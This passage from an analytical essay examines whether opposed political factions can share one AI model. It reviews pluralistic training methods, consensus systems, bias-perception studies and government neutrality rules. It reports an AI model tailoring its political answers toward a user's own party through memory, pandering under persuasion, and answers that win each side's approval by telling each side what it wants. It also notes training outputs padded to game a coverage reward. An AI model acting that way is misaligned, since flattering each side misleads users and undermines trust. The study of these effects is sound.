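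Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models is enough for approximate calibration, however many raters there are. On four public datasets, mostly of general requests and summaries, sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always picks one answer. That is a fairly weak baseline, since an ordinary reward model can predict a 60/40 split.

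Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the public unusually often, though this somewhat reduces calibration. The removal is meant to exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude the views of a small faction. If 90% of people support legal abortion and 10% oppose it, the opponents' reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person nine times as often as the supporters' does. A developer that removed every model with more than five times the lowest disagreement rate would exclude the opponents' view entirely. Halpern and colleagues say that calibration may not suit highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

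Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want an assistant to give each group's favourite answer about as often as the group's size warrants. Comparisons of pairs don't reveal how many people rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit. If 60% of raters prefer the supporters' essay to the balanced answer, at most 40% can have the balanced answer as their favourite. So the method finds each answer's worst result against any rival, *u*, and gives the answer with probability

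*u* / (the sum of *u* over all answers).

If raters report their true rankings in the 60/40 example, *u* is 0.6 for the supporters' essay and 0.4 for each of the other two answers. The assistant therefore gives the supporters' essay 43% of the time and each of the others 29%. The balanced answer gets 29% even though it is nobody's favourite, because the comparisons are consistent with 40% of people liking it best. On average, supporters get a value of 0.66 and opponents 0.51. Both would get 0.8 if the assistant always gave the balanced answer, so proportionality leaves both factions worse off here.

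The best feature of Kim and colleagues' method is its resistance to manipulation. In a test with rankings of 20 films, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary training, but by less than 0.1 under a version of their method. They also tested language models, though on favourite colours and answer styles labelled by GPT-4.1 rather than on political opinions.

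### Putting every viewpoint in one answer

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that attaches six small "community" models to a large one. The researchers trained the small models on news and social media from the left, centre and right. When a user asks about abortion, each small model writes a comment, and the large model combines the comments into one answer. The system can also be steerable, using only the comment that best fits the user's chosen perspective, or distributional, weighting the communities by size.

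The researchers checked how many of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the answer. Their system covered 68.5% more of them on average than the alternatives, but it still covered only about 29% of the values on their list with ChatGPT as the large model, and 15% with a version of Llama 2. Only about half of the small models' comments were reflected at all in the final answer, and a third of the answer's sentences contained nothing from them. Comments from the left and right were included about equally often, but either faction might still find its best argument missing.

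If a community complains that the system ignores it, the developer can train one more small model without retraining the large one. But a model trained on partisan media learns the arguments partisans publish, which may differ from those that ordinary members of the faction would want an assistant to make for them.

A more recent method, from *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), trains a single model to cover many viewpoints by default. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a second model compares the viewpoints in each answer with a reference list. Each viewpoint can match at most one item, so repeating a popular argument earns no extra points. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering the list, up to 0.3 for keeping its viewpoints distinct and up to 0.2 for its format. Training makes answers that score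 above their batch's average more likely. When Fu and colleagues left out the points for distinctness, the answers kept getting longer, because padding was an easy way to cover more of the list.

They tested the training partly on political questions from the survey by Westwood and colleagues, using the Overton pluralism benchmark described earlier. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.363 after this training, compared with 0.265 when it was only told to give several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 0.376 with just an instruction. The training therefore helped a small model nearly match a much larger one, but these scores don't show that a leading assistant would benefit.

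The political scores also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people on either side. A language model also wrote the reference lists used in training, though people had reviewed them. The reward depends on whether a viewpoint appears, not on how well the answer expresses it, so one grudging sentence about the moral status of the fetus might get as much reward as one that opponents of abortion would be glad to have written.

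### Statements that a group will endorse

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in Britain with small groups, usually of five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

Each person privately writes a short opinion. A language model turns the opinions into several possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings. The participants rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election, which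 uses rankings to discourage exaggeration, contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to be a fair summary or to include the minority's view. People preferred the statement revised after criticism over the original 64–68% of the time.

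People's positions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when they only read each other's opinions. The initial statements weighted the majority and minority in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more than its share. That might appeal to a smaller faction but not a larger one.

This is the best evidence that a trained system can write political text that people who disagree will endorse. Still, the researchers didn't recruit committed opponents, and they screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so a group of five might mostly agree to begin with. The 56% also combines everyone's preferences, so it doesn't show whether both sides of a dispute approved.

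The machine's task also differs from an assistant's, because the machine writes for five people whose opinions it has just read, while an assistant writes for millions of strangers. A developer could give the machine opinions written by a sample of each faction and use the winning statement as the answer for everyone. But a statement of common ground on abortion might amount to support for better contraception and maternity care, which would be little help to someone who wanted to understand the disagreement.

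*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should work out their own views through discussion. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed, but doesn't inform them.

### Scoring agreement across groups

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants in this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, proposed 1,127 statements on the online platform Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. Polis sorted people into two groups by how they voted.

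The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree (with a small adjustment for groups that cast few votes). A statement with 60% support in each of two groups scores 0.36. One with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other also averages 60% but scores 0.27. A high score doesn't guarantee a majority in each group, since a statement with 95% and 40% support scores 0.38, higher than either of the others.

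Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. Raters found the models about equally helpful and harmless, and the publicly guided model showed less social bias on a standard test. But nobody asked the two groups if they approved of either model's answers about politics. The method also tends to leave out the disputes that divide factions. For example, it left out a statement that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty first, because neither got enough support from both groups. Most people can agree that an assistant should be balanced and still disagree about what a balanced answer on abortion would contain.

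X's Community Notes system estimates agreement from ratings alone. It predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n* with the formula

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness apart from its viewpoint. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a heavier penalty on large values of *i*ₙ than on large values of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. It therefore attributes high ratings to a viewpoint shared by the rater and the note where it can, and X shows a note only if *i*ₙ is high enough.

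Suppose 80 people from one side and 20 from the other rate a note, and 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second find it helpful, or 74% overall. If the two groups' viewpoints are equally far from zero in opposite directions, then before the penalty is applied, the formula gives a figure of about 50% for someone in the middle, regardless of which side has more raters.

In 2024 Soham De and colleagues reported that requiring support from both sides left 91% of posts with at least one proposed note showing no note at all. They built a system called Supernotes to provide notes for some of these posts. A language model combines the proposed notes into many candidates, and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, picks the one most likely to appeal to people with different views. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75% of the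 time.

In 2025 Haiwen Li and colleagues proposed using such ratings as the reward for training the language model that writes the notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. This could produce an assistant whose factual corrections both sides accept. It is less clear that the method would help with disagreements about values, because a note can correct a false figure about abortion but can't settle whether abortion should be legal.

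### PRISM and Community Alignment

Neither of the two public datasets that seem suited to testing these methods on politics can show whether factions accept an answer. In one of them, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from AI, and most then talked to language models and scored the answers. The dataset covers 21 models and 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects. But people wrote their own prompts, so supporters and opponents of legal abortion rarely scored the same text. A low score from an opponent could mean that she disliked the answer or that she had asked a harder question.

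Community Alignment, a dataset Meta released in 2025, partly fixes this because many people judged the same answers to some of its prompts. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers that differed along broad cultural lines, such as traditional versus secular values. Like rankings, these choices don't show whether anyone found an answer fair enough to use. Cultural values are also only loosely related to the positions factions take on abortion or taxes.

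### Testing the trained models

Nobody appears to have shown yet that any of these training methods raises approval among opposed factions on live political questions. The Habermas Machine comes closest, but its results are not broken down by side. Any new method also has to do better than the balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' survey. GPT-5.4 wrote those answers from instructions, with no special training.

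A direct test would compare four versions of one model. The first would get ordinary preference training, and the second would be the same model with an instruction to write balanced answers. The third would be trained with MaxMin-RLHF, using both factions' ratings on a fixed scale, and the fourth with Fu and colleagues' rewards for covering viewpoints. People on both sides of, say, 30 political issues would provide the training ratings. Researchers would then test the versions on ten other issues, including abortion, using questions people had really asked. The test issues need to be different because a model could do well on the training issues just by learning which phrases each side likes.

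New participants from each side, including some with strong views, would rate answers without knowing which version produced them. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in one side's approval score would take about 565 ratings of each version from that side, assuming, as earlier, that ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. Testing four versions with both sides would take about 4,500 ratings, or roughly 1,100 people rating four answers each. Judging abortion separately would take about 4,500 more ratings, all on that issue.

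A version would succeed if it raised the less satisfied side's approval by at least 0.05 over the instructed version, without lowering the other side's approval or making more factual errors. If no version succeeded, developers could rely on a written instruction for their own products.

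## Whether acceptance lasts outside experiments

Stray and colleagues hid the models' names from their raters, so they measured approval of the text alone. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows what she is using and has probably heard things about the company behind it. Her opinion of the company could make her reject an answer she would otherwise have approved of. The product may also store a good deal of information about her, and an answer tailored to it could win her approval, but the other side would never see that answer.

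### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people hear that an assistant favours the other party. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

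Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four introductions. One group saw only a waiting screen, and another read that no AI system is perfectly neutral. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read a similar warning and facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans in this group learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump.

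| Introduction | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 | |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| Warning about training data and Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The general remark about imperfect neutrality made no measurable difference, so a developer can probably admit that its assistant isn't perfectly neutral without losing much. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned their belief altogether from 34% to 22%.

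Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. With either warning, members of both parties were more likely to think so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The stronger warning seemed to reduce persuasion more among Democrats, perhaps because more Republicans were already suspicious, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). The pooled figure of 28% is therefore the best estimate for either party. Strong and weak partisans didn't react measurably differently.

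People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more during the conversation. Afterwards, they were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, and their trust in AI chatbots in general was 0.10 standard deviations lower. If the answers follow a bell curve, the 0.20 difference puts the average warned person's willingness at about the 42nd percentile of people who got no warning.

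These effects are modest, and most of the persuasion survived. But the warnings were only a few sentences long, whereas a real campaign against a company could go on for months. The facts about Altman were true in both versions, so campaigners can honestly tell each party that the head of OpenAI has supported the other, and no improvement in ChatGPT's answers would change that. On the other hand, ChatGPT's replies were openly persuasive, which gave people something to resist. A warning might matter less to someone reading a balanced answer about abortion. DiGiuseppe and Robison also measured reactions to a single conversation, so the effect might fade as people used the assistant more, or grow as they heard more accusations.

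### Trust and use by party

In the 2025 survey by Westwood and colleagues, Americans saw more left-wing slant in OpenAI's models than in any other company's. Yet Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, which suggests that people don't judge companies by their assistants' political answers. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's scores in the two parties were only 1 point apart, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

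Other surveys show a similar split over AI companies in general. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults, in the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026*, whether they were confident that US companies would develop AI responsibly. The parties differed, though they hadn't meaningfully done so two years earlier. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report* for the polling firm Morning Consult, averaged net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't) over ten AI brands. Democrats' net trust had been above 12 in October 2025, and by April 2026 the gap between the parties was the widest the firm had recorded.

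The parties differ much less in what they use. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* covers recent use of particular assistants, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports how many voters expected to consult a chatbot about candidates.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT recently | 51% | 56% | EMI Research Solutions |
| Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | 17% | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* |
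| Not confident that companies will develop AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Average net trust in ten AI brands | 7.4 | about 18 | Laughlin |

About half of each party uses ChatGPT, so in that sense the two already share an assistant. But acceptance also requires trust, and people can use a product they distrust because their job requires it or they know of nothing better. Trust is fairly low in both parties. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, only 32% chose "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

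But most of these questions aren't about political fairness. A Democrat may distrust OpenAI because she fears for her job or dislikes its leaders' dealings with Trump, and still think ChatGPT's answer about abortion is fair. Axios says the change of president and worries about jobs are likely reasons for the shift. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether either party accepts ChatGPT's political answers, but they suggest that a company's standing with a party can change a lot in two years for reasons unrelated to those answers.

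Many people have also not yet formed an opinion of AI companies. Laughlin reports that 44% of adults had no opinion of OpenAI or didn't know, and 73% said the same of Anthropic. The two parties may view Anthropic similarly partly because few people in either have heard much about it. Opinion of AI in general can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

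### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

ChatGPT's memory lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations when it answers a new question. A group at Princeton University measured how this affected its political answers in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

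Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory. The researchers asked each question twice in each setting, which let them compare the difference that memory made with how much ChatGPT's answers vary within the same setting.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That is roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and few users would notice it. If answers move equally far for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get answers 0.20 standard deviations further apart than without memory. These results are preliminary, and language models judged the slant, so the figures could change.

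Some individual answers changed much more. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for, the answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. When answers changed, they usually differed in emphasis, while their tone and sources stayed much the same.

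ChatGPT may shift its emphasis to suit a user's interests without guessing her party or trying to please her. If she has often asked about her medical bills, for example, an answer about the Senate race that gives more space to health care may be more useful to her. It may also favour the Democrat if health care is that candidate's best issue. The audit can't distinguish this kind of help from flattery, but either way each faction gets an answer that leans a little towards its own side.

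The shifts were much larger in *AI Pandering*, but its simulated users were told to debate the chatbot and convince it, and they continued until they judged that they had succeeded or never would. The Princeton audit used participants' accounts only to ask questions. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the audit about long arguments, but worse evidence about what happens when someone looks up a candidate.

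### Pleasing each side with a different answer

In the earlier abortion example, the best shared answer scored only 0.3 with both factions, while an assistant that gave each side its own essay would score 0.9 with both. The second assistant's developer could truthfully report equally high approval from supporters and opponents of legal abortion.

But the two factions would have approved of different texts. If researchers showed each side what the other had received, the scores would fall to 0.1. Ordinary satisfaction surveys leave out this simple test of whether acceptance is shared. Approval that fails the test depends on people not comparing answers. For example, a married couple who disagree about a ballot measure might each ask the assistant about it and each be told that their own side has the better arguments. Once they compare answers, neither has much reason to trust the assistant.

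Not all personalisation has this problem. A voter in Texas should hear about the candidates in Texas, and a teenager may need a simpler explanation than a lawyer. Both factions could see these differences and still think the assistant was fair. The same may be true of a slant that the user requests. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let people choose their assistant's political leaning, not adjust it without telling them. That is more honest, and it answers some of the case for adaptive assistants, but a Republican who approves of the conservative setting may still object to the liberal one.

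### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. That December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it. His memorandum, known as M-26-04, restates the order's two principles:

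- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The exception for slant that users request or can see seems to permit an openly partisan assistant. It is less clear whether the exception permits ChatGPT's memory effect, which users neither request nor see, though OpenAI may not intend it either.

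Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a document summarising the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filter details, the results of bias tests such as paired political requests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy foreign governments. Vought advises agencies not to demand the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. They can cancel a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

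The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, shows how one agency applied the memorandum. It includes a clause for new contracts that requires vendors to test for bias, repeat their checks every year and fix any problems at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't. The clause doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories and other sites.

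The clause also changes the standard. The memorandum mainly forbids developers from intentionally building in ideology, which is close to what Patten calls neutrality of intent, whereas the department requires that a model's default behaviour not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A model with an unintended slant from its training text could meet the first standard and fail the second.

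The department's standard, taken literally, also conflicts with truth-seeking. A model's statement that the climate is warming puts the opposite viewpoint at a disadvantage. Presumably no contracting officer would withhold payment over that, but the clause has no rule for which principle takes priority, and officials may have to decide when the evidence is less one-sided.

### Who defines neutrality

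Supporters of the rules have a good argument. A taxpayer who dislikes the answers from one agency's chatbot can't take her tax question to another agency, so the government has more reason to insist on neutrality in the models it uses than in those people choose for themselves. The Energy Department's letter mentions the government's obligation to serve all citizens equitably. Conservatives also had grounds for complaint. Brookings notes that Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and America's founders, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. Most Americans who judged leading models in 2025 saw a lean to the left.

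Critics fear that officials will treat their own party's views as neutral, and they point to the executive order's list of ideological concepts, which includes systemic racism and "transgenderism". The memorandum leaves out that list and refers only to "ideological dogmas". This makes its wording more even-handed but gives more discretion to officials, who answer to a president from one party. If a model tells a housing official that discrimination explains part of the racial gap in mortgage approvals, one administration might consider this an accurate summary of research and the next might consider it dogma.

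The main assistants showed little sign in 2025 of having shifted under political pressure. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and found that most of the mainstream ones still leaned left. Grok had moved right on one quiz but still scored left on the other. Brookings ran the test before the memorandum came out, so the results don't reflect any effect of the contract rules. An owner can change an assistant quickly, however. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates.

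Even a fair official standard might not produce acceptance. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 74% of Democrats lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up 20 percentage points since 2024, while the figure for Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. If this administration declared an assistant neutral, that would probably do little to reassure Democrats and could make some more suspicious. Republicans might well react the same way if a Democratic administration did so.

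### The Dutch warning

In October 2025, before national elections, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" when they gave voting advice. It said systems from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and others favoured certain parties, and suggested this might break the EU's AI Act. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, point out that many Europeans would reject Trump's demands for neutral AI while accepting a similar complaint from their own regulator. They ask why a chatbot should have to be more neutral than a newspaper, and how anyone could measure neutrality without bias. They prefer a wide choice of models with different outlooks.

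The comparison with newspapers is only partly convincing. Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, but Dutch voters may have taken the chatbots' advice to be impartial. The regulator's complaint was also about a narrower task than the American rules cover. If a voter lists her views and a chatbot recommends a party that opposes most of them, people from any party can see the mistake without having to decide whether systemic racism is an ideology. A developer can also avoid most of the problem by having its assistant compare the parties without recommending one, as ChatGPT nearly always did in the Princeton audit.

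The two governments also used different powers. The American rules apply only to models that agencies buy, though a developer may find it easier to train one model for everybody. The Dutch authority took the milder step of issuing a warning and passing its findings to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, but any action by the Commission could affect the assistants that the public uses. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt worry about how a less liberal government would use such powers, and cite a Turkish court that partially blocked Grok in July 2025 for insulting religious values, the country's founder and President Erdoğan.

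### Evidence over several years

To find out whether acceptance lasts, researchers would have to follow the same people through events that could end it. A study from 2027 to the end of 2029 would cover the next US presidential election and the first year of the next administration. Every few months, people on each side of several issues would say whether they found the assistant they normally used fair enough to use and trust. The researchers would also record, with permission, how much participants used it, since people may exaggerate their complaints if they think a company will respond.

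Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in one side's acceptance would take about 1,530 people on that side in each round if the researchers drew a new sample every time. Fewer would be enough if they questioned the same people repeatedly, but if a third of the participants dropped out, the study would need to start with about 2,300 on each side to keep 1,530.

The study would also need a record of what the assistant said, because trust could fall after a change in either its answers or its reputation. MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT-led project to document what major AI systems say about elections. Records from participants' own accounts, like Princeton's, would be better because they would include the effects of the assistant's memory. With participants' consent, the researchers could show each side the answers the other side received.

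If Democrats and Republicans swapped levels of trust in the assistant when the presidency changed hands, even though its answers stayed the same, acceptance would depend mainly on who was in power. Better answers would then do little to make it last. If at least 60% of each side accepted the assistant throughout, and each side thought the assistant also answered the other side fairly, the two factions would be sharing it.
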